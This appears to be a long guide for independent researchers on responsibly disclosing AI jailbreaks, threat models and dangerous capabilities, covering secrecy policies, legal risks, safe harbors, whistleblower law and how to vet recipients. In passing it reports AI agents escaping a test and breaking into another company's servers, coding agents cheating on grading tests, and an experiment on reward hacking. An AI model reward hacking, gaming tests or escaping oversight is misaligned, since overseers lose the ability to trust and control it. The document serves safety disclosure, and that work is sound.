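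In 2019, Connor Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2. Three years later, Conjecture, the AI company he led, published a more formal policy that sorted information into three circles of access. Secret information stayed with selected individuals, private information could circulate within a wider trusted group, and public information could go to anyone. The policy called for a record of who had access, and staff needed permission to move information into a wider circle.

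Such a policy reverses the usual burden of proof, since someone has to make a case for publishing. A researcher can still get a second opinion from a colleague who has agreed to the same rules. But outsiders can't check the work or learn from its mistakes. In 2020 MIRI said that the research push it began in 2017 had largely failed, but people elsewhere had seen little of the work and couldn't easily tell why.

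A lone researcher can't join these circles just by having a finding to share. The policies cover what an organization's own staff discover, and they work because staff have signed contracts and somebody has the authority to say no. An outsider who tells a friend has only the friend's promise to keep the finding secret.

A leading developer has experts who could judge the method, but it also has the strongest commercial reason to use it. Telling all the leading developers would avoid favoring one, but then all of them could train more capable models with it.

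An outsider can copy part of Conjecture's arrangement by keeping a list of who knows about the finding and letting one adviser veto telling anyone else. If the adviser thinks governments or safety researchers should prepare for more capable models, the finder may be able to warn them in general terms. Others may be close to the same discovery, so the unilateralist's curse is another reason for the finder not to decide alone to release the method.

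#### The case for sharing some information

Researchers can keep a training method secret and still share some of what they know about what models can do. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano argued for sharing tests for AI agents, the results, and descriptions of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. He also favored sharing small design improvements that were hard to separate from the results.

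Christiano's main reason for sharing was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A company may protect a model poorly because it doesn't realize how much damage a thief could do with it. Even a careful developer may wrongly assume that its model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to dangerous abilities they know about. The people advancing AI already have a good sense of what models can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

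He also thought faster progress did less harm than it seemed. If researchers improve AI agents today, they use up easy improvements that others would have made later. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would slow later progress by half a day. He also guessed that a day of preparation would be worth at least twice as much once AI was very powerful. On those numbers, the half day regained is worth about as much as the day lost. He accepted estimates from no time regained to nine tenths of a day, so faster progress could easily be a net loss or a net gain.

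One reply is that this argument applies much better to measurements than to methods. Researchers at leading laboratories already suspect most of what a test result shows, but they can learn from a new training technique how to do something they can't yet do. Christiano also supported sharing partly because he thought AI agents were unusually safe. They work through steps that people can understand, and he expected them to become about as useful as a human before they showed any serious reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people score their work). That expectation has held up poorly, since coding agents now sometimes cheat on the tests used to grade them.

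People disagreed about sharing at the time too. Christiano expected Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, to still oppose it, even though Yudkowsky's accounts of disaster often involve people badly underestimating AI. ARC Evals, the evaluation group that became METR, was also more cautious than Christiano wanted. When it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude, it left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had built. Christiano said opponents of sharing had mostly not made their arguments explicit, so the written debate was somewhat one-sided.

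A lone researcher can usefully separate a result from the method used to achieve it. Reporting that inexpensive models can now do a dangerous task may help governments and developers prepare. Including the training recipe adds much less to that warning and greatly helps anyone who wants to copy the work. But if the main surprise is that such an improvement is possible, even reporting the result carries an idea hazard.

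### A new way AI could cause catastrophe

A finder may have only an idea about how AI could go badly wrong, such as an unfamiliar way for an AI system to escape human oversight, and no attack or method. Safety researchers call this a threat model. Researchers have usually published such ideas so that developers can test for the danger and design against it. But developers also train models on text from the internet, so a published description of bad behavior might make future models more likely to behave that way.

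Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested this possibility with reward hacking. They trained models of five sizes on one of two collections of artificial documents, one saying that Claude often reward hacks and the other saying that it doesn't. The documents described reward hacking only in general terms, with no examples to copy. The researchers then tested whether the models misled users on writing tasks, told people what they wanted to hear about politics, or tampered with the code that graded them.

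The largest model reward hacked about twice as often after training on documents saying that Claude reward hacks. In the largest models, reasoning about how to get a reward rose from less than 1 percent of cases to several percent. This is surprising because the models had only read about reward hacking and had never been rewarded for it.

Some of the experiment's results are also reassuring. The larger collection contained about 150 million tokens (112 million words), and most of the effect appeared after 59 million tokens. A 2,000-word blog post would make up about 1/56,000 of the full collection. Anthropic's ordinary training for helpful, honest and harmless behavior removed the increase, within the margin of error. The documents saying that Claude does not reward hack made reward hacking less common, so writing about good behavior may help.

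But a single post about a striking idea can attract news stories, papers and thousands of comments, all of which may end up in training data. An agent that can search the web could also find the original post without being trained on it. Hu and colleagues described their setup as something of a worst case, but they studied a kind of misbehavior that was probably already in the models' training data. Nobody yet knows how models would respond to a few documents about something new.

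One response to the experiment recommended continuing to discuss most threat models in public, except those that are new to the public, hard to see without specialist knowledge, or especially terrible if they came true. The finder would take those privately to the people best placed to act, including someone senior at each leading laboratory who could make sure the company trained its models against the behavior.

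That would work only if later training can reliably remove the behavior, which one experiment on reward hacking can't establish. It would also leave independent researchers with outdated ideas about the risks, and people could no longer use forums to find errors in one another's reasoning. A less drastic option is to keep the discussion open to people but make it harder for companies to collect as training data. After the experiment, one forum developer proposed letting authors restrict posts to logged-in users, though members could still copy them elsewhere.

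Shevlane and Dafoe's test usually favors publishing a threat model, because many people can help develop tests and safeguards. The case for publishing is weaker if the idea would also give a person or a future model a workable plan they wouldn't otherwise have. A finder can often publish the general danger and the safeguard needed, and send the steps of the plan only to people who can test for them.

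Few lone researchers know anyone senior at even one laboratory, but an evaluator such as METR may be able to make an introduction, as with a jailbreak. The finder should also check whether a chatbot service trains on users' conversations before asking the chatbot to improve the write-up. Some services do unless users opt out, which could put the idea into the training data the finder is trying to keep it out of.

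## Legal exposure and legal protection

A researcher who has only thought of a new danger has probably broken no rule, but one who jailbroke a model to find it has almost certainly breached the company's terms of service and may also have broken a law. A good report records exactly what the researcher did and when, which can serve as evidence against them, so it makes sense to consider the legal risk before sending it.

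### Rules a finder may already have broken

OpenAI's terms forbid users from bypassing its safety measures, so a jailbreak breaches them. The company can close the account or sue for breach of contract, but the breach alone is rarely a crime.

A closed account is a more likely penalty than legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A ban can also cut off access to the conversation history that proves the finding, so it is safer to complete the log before contacting the company.

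Companies sometimes describe a breach of their terms as hacking. In February 2024 OpenAI told a court that The New York Times had paid someone to "hack" its products by using prompts that broke OpenAI's terms to make ChatGPT reproduce the newspaper's articles. OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law.

#### Computer misuse

Computer-misuse laws punish people who enter systems without permission. The main federal one in the US is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they merely use permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

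On that reading, someone who jailbreaks a model through their own account is fairly safe, because the company let them use the model. The court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits. A researcher who uses a stolen developer key, or gets a chatbot to open another customer's files, faces much greater legal risk.

Agents add a newer risk. If a finder jailbreaks an agent and directs it at a stranger's server, a prosecutor could treat the finder as the intruder. Even undirected, agents can reach systems the tester never meant them to, as OpenAI's did in an incident the company revealed in July 2026. Intent would matter in court, but testing agents without internet access is safer. If a jailbroken model writes attack code, running that code against someone else's website is illegal even if the finder is only testing whether it works.

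Parliament passed the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 without a defense for security research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on one, so a British researcher should check whether it has become law.

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish unauthorized access, at least in cases that aren't minor, but national laws differ. In January 2024 a German court fined a freelance programmer €3,000 for using a password he had found in a company's software to open its customer database. He had told the company about the flaw, which exposed the data of about 700,000 people. Belgium has protected researchers since 2023 if they report promptly to the affected organization and the national cybersecurity center, do no more than necessary, and don't publish without permission. Portugal adopted a similar exemption in 2025.

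#### Technical locks and exports

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. It is a bigger concern for someone who decrypts the model files inside an app than for someone who types prompts. The Copyright Office already exempts some security research. In October 2024 it declined to add an exemption for research on bias and other harmful AI outputs, mainly because it thought the obstacles to that research came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from section 1201. That reasoning is mildly reassuring for jailbreakers, but it gives no explicit protection to a safety researcher who has to break a lock.

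US export controls can apply to an email. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if both people are in the United States. Technology for producing certain pathogens and toxins is controlled, so a researcher may need a license before sending a biological design file to a specialist abroad.

Reporting a software flaw is usually easier. US and EU controls on technology for hacking tools exempt vulnerability disclosure, which is sharing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. The exemption doesn't clearly cover a weapons jailbreak.

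US export rules also mostly exclude published information, so a public post may be legal when a private email to a foreign expert is not. That is a poor reason to publish something dangerous. The finder can send the expert a description without technical details and ask a lawyer about sharing those details.

### Material that is illegal to possess

Sexual images of children need separate treatment because a finder can commit a crime by keeping them as evidence. Longpre and colleagues describe these as strict-liability cases, meaning that guilt doesn't depend on intent. That term isn't quite accurate, because US prosecutors have to show that the person knew what the file was. But neither a good motive nor a research purpose is a defense.

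Synthetic sexual images of children can be illegal too. US federal law covers computer-generated images that are practically indistinguishable from those of a real child, and UK law also covers some drawings and cartoons. Researchers should not prompt a model for such images, even to test whether it complies. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorized organizations run that test, because testers could not legally do so without special permission.

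A researcher who comes across child sexual abuse material by accident should stop immediately and make no copies or screenshots. In the US, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children takes reports through its CyberTipline. In the UK, the Internet Watch Foundation takes reports of images online, while the police deal with files on a person's own device. Most EU countries have a national hotline.

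US law gives a defense to someone who has fewer than three images of child sexual abuse and promptly destroys them or reports them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. Because this defense is so narrow, someone who finds such images should call a criminal lawyer the same day and describe the material without sending it.

The developer still needs to know that its model can produce these images. A text-only message with the model version and the time lets staff find the output in their own records. US online services have to report apparent abuse material they discover to the CyberTipline, and their report may identify the account involved. A message to the developer could therefore reach the police.

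Reporting forms offer little help with this. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems and found guidance on such material in only one, the AI Incident Database. Google's bounty program sends people to a separate form for illegal content.

A 2023 investigation showed how to report a contaminated dataset without spreading it. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory suspected that LAION-5B, a collection of billions of links to images used to train image generators, included abuse material. He used software to compare the images' hashes with those of known abuse images, and child-protection organizations checked the matches and confirmed more than 1,000. LAION, the nonprofit that published the dataset, took it offline and released a cleaned version in August 2024. A lone researcher can't normally get the lists of known hashes, but can tell a hotline which dataset looks suspicious and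 why.

US law generally punishes people for distributing weapons instructions only if they intend or know that someone will use the instructions for a violent crime. In the UK, possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist can bring up to 15 years in prison unless the person has a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research. An unaffiliated researcher might have to persuade a court that their work was academic research, which is another reason not to collect more harmful answers than the report needs.

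| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access | CFAA and state laws | Computer Misuse Act 1990 | National laws based on a 2013 directive |
| Protection for security research | Federal policy against charges | No defense in the original Act | Exemptions in some countries, such as Belgium and Portugal |
| Possessing weapons instructions | Usually legal without criminal intent | Can be a crime without a reasonable excuse | Depends on the country |
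| Possessing child abuse images | Crime | Crime | Crime |

### Promises not to prosecute or sue

#### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a person has to access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of product safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money to keep quiet does not qualify.

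It is unclear how much AI safety testing the policy covers. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for more guidance. A trick that makes an agent leak private data is easy to describe as a security flaw, but this is harder when a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to an ordinary question, because nobody has broken into anything.

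A CFAA charge is also least likely in that second case, because the user had permission to ask questions. The gap matters more to people whose safety tests involve automated collection, several accounts or access to parts of the system that the company has closed.

The policy guides federal prosecutors but gives a defendant no rights in court, and a later administration could withdraw it. State prosecutors can still use their own computer-crime laws, and a company can sue under the CFAA if the intrusion cost it at least $5,000.

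#### HackerOne's safe harbor

A company can reduce legal uncertainty by promising not to take legal action against people who test its products in good faith. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard promise for AI, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action and waive some restrictive terms of service. It also agrees to support the researcher if a third party makes a claim over authorized work.

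The promise covers attempts to get past a model's safeguards as well as tests for unintended outputs. HackerOne's guide for companies, *Safe Harbor*, says that a company may not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and that the two sides should look to common research practice if they disagree. The company also can't withdraw protection retroactively after a dispute. These terms are better for a finder than a promise that applies only if the company approves of the report.

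HackerOne automatically gives new programs its older safe harbor for software research, but companies have to opt in to the AI version as a separate setting. Adopting it doesn't change which reports a program accepts, so a company could promise not to sue someone over a jailbreak and still reject the report as out of scope.

When HackerOne announced its AI safe harbor, it did not name any developer that had adopted it. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but that shows only that Anthropic uses the platform. Adopters display a badge on their program page, so a finder can check there and save a dated copy. A finder who tested before the badge appeared should ask whether the safe harbor covers earlier work.

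#### The wording researchers asked for

HackerOne's promise followed several years of lobbying by researchers. A 2024 study, summarized in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside AI research. It proposed that developers protect good-faith researchers from account suspension and lawsuits. Protection from suspension would be more useful to most lone researchers.

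In 2025, Longpre and Appel proposed that a developer publish rules for outside testers and commit to taking no legal action against a researcher unless it had evidence that the researcher had broken them. The researcher would not have to prove good intentions. The weakness is that the developer writes the rules. If they forbid automated testing or any attempt to elicit dangerous answers, even a careful researcher could break them soon after starting.

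#### What a company's promise cannot cover

A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors, but it still helps, because permission to access a system is a strong defense against a charge of unauthorized access. That defense doesn't apply to charges of possessing illegal images or breaking export controls.

HackerOne's safe harbor applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and other companies don't have to follow it. If Anthropic adopted it, a researcher could test Claude under its protection but would need separate permission to try the same prompt on Google's Gemini. A chatbot on a shop's website may involve the shop, the model's developer and a cloud provider, each with its own terms.

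GitHub's bounty program for software flaws protects researchers unusually well when a report affects a third party. GitHub shares details of the report with the third party only after telling the researcher and getting the third party's commitment not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with the researcher's written permission. A researcher can ask an AI developer for the same terms before allowing it to share a report.

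Foreign authorities also make their own decisions, and a company's promise doesn't change the laws they enforce. A British researcher who tests an American model, for example, may have to consider the UK's Computer Misuse Act as well as American law.

### Whistleblower laws and who counts as an insider

Whistleblower laws mostly stop employers from punishing workers, so they do little for a finder who has no employer. They still matter to people with looser ties to a company, such as contractors, bounty participants and researchers with a grant.

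California's SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, but its whistleblower section covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. These employees are protected only if they report a breach of the law itself or a catastrophic danger, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

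The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees, self-employed contractors, volunteers and trainees who learn of a breach of certain EU laws through their work. Since August 2026 those laws have included the AI Act. The directive also protects someone who goes public if they first reported to the authorities and got no adequate response in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. It does not excuse a separate crime, such as hacking, committed to get the information.

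UK law protects "workers", who include employees and many people who do work personally under a contract. It protects a worker who reports a danger to someone's health or safety even if the employer has broken no law, which matters here because many AI hazards are legal.

The US has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports about breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a worker who proved retaliation would get their job back with double back pay.

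*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls the bill the strongest proposal so far because it would protect workers who report dangers that aren't yet illegal. AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to also protect workers who go public when other reports have failed or the danger is imminent. It also wants to stop employers from using confidentiality agreements to discourage reports.

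The bill has stalled. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups urging the Senate labor committee, which has jurisdiction, to act. By June 2026 that committee had taken no recorded action. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons then offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The House and a Senate committee had passed their versions by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), but the defense bill was not yet law. Anyone hoping to rely on the amendment will need to check whether it is in the final text.

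#### Contractors, bounty participants and grantees

| Person | California's SB 53 | Proposed US bill | EU directive | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee | Only in certain safety jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contractor | No | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Bounty participant | No | Unclear | Possibly | Probably not |
| Grantee | No | Probably not | Possibly | Probably not |
| Outsider with no agreement | No | No | No | No |

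The uncertain cases depend on what counts as work. The bill's text, as published by the U.S. Congress, defines an employer as someone who pays a person "in exchange for the covered individual providing work". OpenAI would count as the employer of a tester it pays by the hour. A company might also count as the employer of a bounty participant after paying a reward, but someone whose report the company rejected has received nothing, and so may have the least protection despite having the most to complain about.

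A grant is usually weaker evidence of a working relationship. If a developer pays for a study it ordered, the researcher looks like a contractor, but someone given money or free access to pursue their own ideas may not be providing work to the developer. A grant from a foundation creates no working relationship with the developer whose model the researcher tests.

In the EU, a bounty participant could argue that they are self-employed and learned of a breach through that work. A court might agree, but the participant would still need to show a suspected breach of EU law. The UK test is harder to meet, because someone who can enter or leave a bounty at any time usually hasn't agreed to do any work.

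A finder who already has a contract can ask the company to add a clause allowing reports to regulators and other affected developers. That is more reliable than hoping a court will later treat bounty work as employment.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees get more legal protection than outsiders partly because they give up more freedom to speak. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

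Three more recent cases concern contact with an outside evaluator. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

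According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not describe what the researchers had shared.

Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said nobody had given him more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

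The public accounts don't show who is right. OpenAI may have allowed staff to talk to METR but restricted particular documents, and the three may have broken that restriction or only annoyed their managers. Removing sensitive details makes a document less dangerous to share, but it doesn't give an employee permission to share it.

Whistleblower law might not have helped. Grassley's bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor who could act on the problem. METR is none of these, though a lawyer might argue that OpenAI had given it authority to investigate.

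An outsider who discovered a jailbreak at home can describe it to METR without an employer's permission, unless they have signed an NDA or accepted disclosure terms that forbid it. But an insider who helps them may be taking a serious risk. It is fairer to ask a friend at a developer which team should receive the report than to ask what their colleagues are saying about it.

### Free and low-cost legal help

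A lawyer is one of the few people who can hear about a possible offense in confidence. The first conversation can cover what the finder accessed, which terms they accepted, what files they hold and which countries are involved. The lawyer rarely needs the working prompt. A lawyer can also send a report without naming the client, which is useful when the recipient doesn't accept anonymous reports.

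In the US, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit, advises security researchers through its Coders' Rights Project and can refer people to other lawyers. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund helps pay for representation when someone faces legal trouble over good-faith research. Some university clinics, including Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, take clients for free. These organizations are most familiar with software security, so someone who has found a jailbreak that produces weapons information should ask early whether they handle such cases. Whistleblower Aid and the Government Accountability Project help people who work for the organization they want to report.

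In the UK, the charity Protect runs a free advice line on whistleblowing at work. An outsider has fewer specialist options, though the charity Advocate can sometimes find a barrister who will work for free. Anyone the police question at a station in England or Wales can get free legal advice, whatever their income, and should take it before explaining the research.

EU countries must make free advice available to whistleblowers, and the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority and France's Maison des Lanceurs d'Alerte both provide it. A finder who has no work relationship with the company can start with the national cybersecurity center, which may explain the local rules on reporting flaws but can't act as the finder's lawyer. In Germany, the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, has long passed on reports for people who would rather not contact a company themselves.

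Finding a lawyer may take days, and a serious flaw may need attention sooner. Before then, the finder can send the developer a short warning that names the model and the type of harm, and wait for legal advice before explaining how they found the flaw.

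## Choosing whom to trust

A lawyer has to keep a client's secrets. Most other recipients have no such duty to a stranger, so a researcher has to judge from the outside whether to trust them, often within days and without meeting anyone.

### What makes finders trust a recipient

Research on software security shows what people who report flaws want from a recipient. In 2016 the Awareness and Adoption Working Group, part of a project convened by the US Commerce Department, surveyed 414 security researchers. Of these, 92 percent generally used some form of coordinated disclosure. Only 15 percent expected a bounty, while 70 percent expected regular communication about the bug. Sixty percent said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a vendor.

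Most researchers who chose another route, such as going public, had lost patience with a vendor that communicated badly. According to CyberScoop, they argued that the threat of publication is sometimes the only reason a company fixes a bug. Bug bounty hunters have since said that their most serious problems are unanswered messages and disputes over reports.

These people were reporting ordinary software bugs, and the worst they usually had to fear from a vendor was delay or a lawsuit. They rarely had to worry that someone on the vendor's staff might copy instructions for making a pathogen. The research therefore explains why finders value a prompt reply, but it's little help in judging whether a recipient can keep dangerous information secure.

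A poor reply may also come from embarrassment rather than bad faith. In *People were not happy when admitting mistakes*, Rivera Pérez, Tjin Tjoen Jin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 security professionals at 15 organizations about how they run disclosure programs, and found that one obstacle was defensiveness inside the organization.

### Tests a finder can apply

#### Power and skill

The recipient should be able to do something useful with the finding. A finder can check this by asking what the recipient would change in response and looking for an earlier case in which it made a change. O'Brien and colleagues include a less obvious group among those with some power, the companies that rent out computing power. These companies can tighten security, keep records and cut off customers who break the rules.

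The person who reads a report may know little about its subject. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024) studied volunteers and others who maintain open-source software and review bug bounty reports. These maintainers have often lacked a security background. Someone who maintains a biological design tool may be in the same position.

An outsider can best judge a group's skill by its published work. By this measure, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is strong on jailbreaks. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reported that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. In an earlier talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said his team at AISI had spent two years on such work with most of the leading developers. He said the team had broken every frontier model it tested, though the attacks were getting much harder.

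But skill in one field doesn't carry over to another. When Barton-Cooper wanted to know how dangerous his jailbreak's biological answers were, a biologist at SecureBio reviewed some of them and found that the instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically wrong but still contained extensive, usable detail on high-risk topics. A jailbreak expert could have confirmed that the model complied but might have missed the mistakes.

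#### Storage and onward sharing

Outsiders can rarely inspect a recipient's security, but they can ask who will be able to open the file, whether anyone will paste it into another company's AI tool, and when the recipient will delete it. Specific answers are a good sign. A recipient that can't offer an encrypted way to send the material probably isn't ready to store it either. Security certificates are weaker evidence than they seem, because they may cover a company's main product and not the mailbox that receives reports.

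The finder should also ask whom the recipient has to tell. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, and an evaluator's contracts may require it to inform a client. A public body may receive a freedom-of-information request for its correspondence, although it can usually withhold details that would endanger people. None of these duties rules out a recipient, but the finder should know about them before sending the method.

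#### Conflicts of interest

A finder can look for conflicts of interest by checking who pays the recipient, who would be embarrassed by the finding and who could profit from it. Much of this information is in client lists, funding pages and staff biographies.

Gleave's biography is a good example because it is so open about his affiliations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave state that FAR.AI tests unreleased models for developers including OpenAI and released ones for governments, including the EU's AI Office. Gleave also sits on the board of the evaluator METR and serves as an expert on the EU AI Act's scientific panel, which can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. These ties make him unusually well placed to get a finding to the right person. They also give him duties to several organizations whose interests may differ, so a finder should ask which of them would learn of the finding.

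Brokers can have a more direct interest. 0DIN (2026) pays for jailbreaks and also sells a scanner with more than 400 attack probes derived from real bug bounties and security research. Testing one's own model with these probes is a legitimate defensive use, but the finder should still ask whether, and when, a submitted technique could end up in the product.

#### Record and accountability

A recipient's public record is better evidence than its promises. 0DIN's log, for instance, includes a low-severity jailbreak of three Claude models that it disclosed in August 2025 and published almost a year later, with the finder's name. Anyone can check those dates, but they don't show whether Anthropic fixed the flaw.

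A recipient may reply to a report without fixing the problem, or fix it without replying. According to iGuRu.gr, Anthropic told a researcher that it had fixed a jailbreak, but he later found that it still worked. SpaceXAI sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply in 2025, yet newer Grok models resisted the same jailbreak much better when he tried it. He couldn't confirm that his report was the reason. A finder should therefore look for evidence of both replies and fixes, and give more weight to fixes.

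The last test is whether anyone can make the recipient explain its decisions. A government institute answers to ministers and legislators. Developers answer to regulators on some matters, and *Policy Pulse* reported in July that Illinois had made safety audits mandatory for frontier AI. SANS, a security training company, noted the same month that software makers and online services now had government guidance on setting up disclosure programs. Guidance can't force a company to answer anyone, but journalists and customers can compare the company's behavior with it.

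Some outside groups grade developers. In the Future of Life Institute's index for summer 2026, a panel of experts gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, a grade that indicates "little external input". Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. The institute isn't neutral, since it campaigns for stricter control of AI. The grade also covers much more than how a company handles reports from outsiders.

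### When the tests disagree

Every recipient has some weakness. A developer can fix its own model and has the staff to understand most reports, but it also rates the severity of the finding and looks better if the rating is low. In June 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, claimed to have "liberated" Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release, and SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic rejected the claim. Anthropic may have been right, but outsiders had no independent grader to ask.

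An evaluator such as METR can be more candid about severity, but it can't change the model, and it may have a small security team. AISI has more skill and reach than most evaluators, but giving AISI a technique also means giving it to a government.

Poor storage is a much more serious weakness than a developer's conflict of interest. A finder can make up for the conflict by telling someone else that the report exists, but nobody can undo a leak. The finder should therefore confirm the recipient's identity and insist on secure storage before sharing any method, but can be more flexible about the other weaknesses.

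The finder usually needs to choose two recipients. The first can repair the flaw, so it gets the technique. The second gets a dated description without the method, and can later ask the first what it did. This second recipient needs independence and persistence more than technical ability, and it can be fairly small because it holds little that anyone would want to steal. The finder has to set this up before signing an NDA or accepting terms that forbid it.

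### The routes compared

In the table, "not stated" means that the published terms described earlier don't settle the point. The table omits FLARE-AI because it delivers reports to other recipients and doesn't judge the reports itself.

| Route | Open without affiliation | Anonymous reports | Freedom to publish | Duty to reply | Outside oversight of decisions | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
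| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | By application | No | No, under NDA | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| Anthropic safety mailbox | Yes | Possible from an alias | With written permission | Unclear for jailbreaks | None | None |
| Anthropic cyber program | Yes | Not stated | After agreeing the timing | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| Google feedback buttons | Yes | No | Not stated | No | None | None |
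| SpaceXAI safety mailbox | Yes | Possible from an alias | Not stated | No | None | None |
| CERT/CC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, may decline | Government sponsor | Not stated |
| 0DIN | Yes | No | Under its own policy | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| METR, FAR.AI and similar groups | Ask first | By agreement | Yes, unless the finder agrees otherwise | No | Own board | None |
| AISI | Ask first | By agreement | Yes, unless the finder agrees otherwise | No | Ministers and Parliament | Not stated |
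| EU AI Office tool | Mainly for insiders | Yes | Not stated | Can send updates | European Ombudsman | Complaint to the Ombudsman |
| IBBIS | Ask first | Not stated | By agreement | No | Expert committee for data requests | Only for people refused data |

CERT/CC has the best terms for an outsider, but a finder who wants privacy has to request it. In its note on the two jailbreaks of 2025, CERT/CC thanked both reporters by name, and the machine-readable version includes their email addresses. Some researchers want that credit, but someone whose finding could attract criminals should choose the anonymous option at the start, because copies of a public note spread quickly.

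The column on replies matters most to a person working alone. No route guarantees an outsider a substantive answer about a jailbreak, which is another reason to send the report to a second recipient and tell them that the first one has it.

### Confirming that a contact is real

Someone who wants a dangerous technique may find it easier to impersonate an expert than to discover the technique. In January 2021 Google reported that North Korean hackers had posed as security researchers, using a blog and fake social media accounts. The hackers asked real researchers to collaborate, then sent them files containing malware. A finder who has publicly hinted at a discovery should expect similar approaches.

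It is safest for the finder to start the contact, by typing the organization's web address themselves, finding the security contact published there and writing to it. If a named person has already approached them, they can ask the published contact whether that person works there and handles such reports. A real employee shouldn't mind the check. Asking in a reply to the original message proves nothing, because an impostor would also say yes.

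News reports can confirm that someone holds a job. SecurityWeek, for example, reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik had joined Anthropic as its head of vulnerability disclosure. This makes her a plausible person to ask for, but it doesn't prove that a message or social media account with her name on it is hers. Her team also might not handle jailbreaks, since her title could refer to Anthropic's work reporting flaws that its models find in other companies' software.

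Before the finder sends the technique, the two people should agree on an encrypted channel and check that nobody has intercepted it. Encrypted email and messaging apps give each conversation or key a short string of characters, which both sides should compare by another route, such as a call to a phone number on the organization's website. A familiar face on a video call isn't enough, because AI can imitate faces and voices. If the organization is small and has no switchboard, the finder can ask the contact to put an agreed word on its official website for an hour.

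#### Why famous people make weak recipients

Writing to a well-known scientist or AI researcher is risky, though their identity and skill are easy to check. Even a trustworthy person may be traveling for two weeks, leaving the message unread, and their assistants may have access to the inbox. The recipient probably has no system for storing dangerous files and no duty to reply, and their fame makes their accounts attractive to hackers. If they change jobs or lose interest, the report may be lost.

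A famous person can still help a lot by introducing the finder to an organization. That takes one short message, and the famous person doesn't need to know the method.

### Pliny the Liberator's private offer

Pliny usually publishes his findings. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reported his announcement on X that he had jailbroken OpenAI's new open-weight models. OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 challenge for researchers to report new risks in those models, so he probably gave up a chance at a prize by posting.

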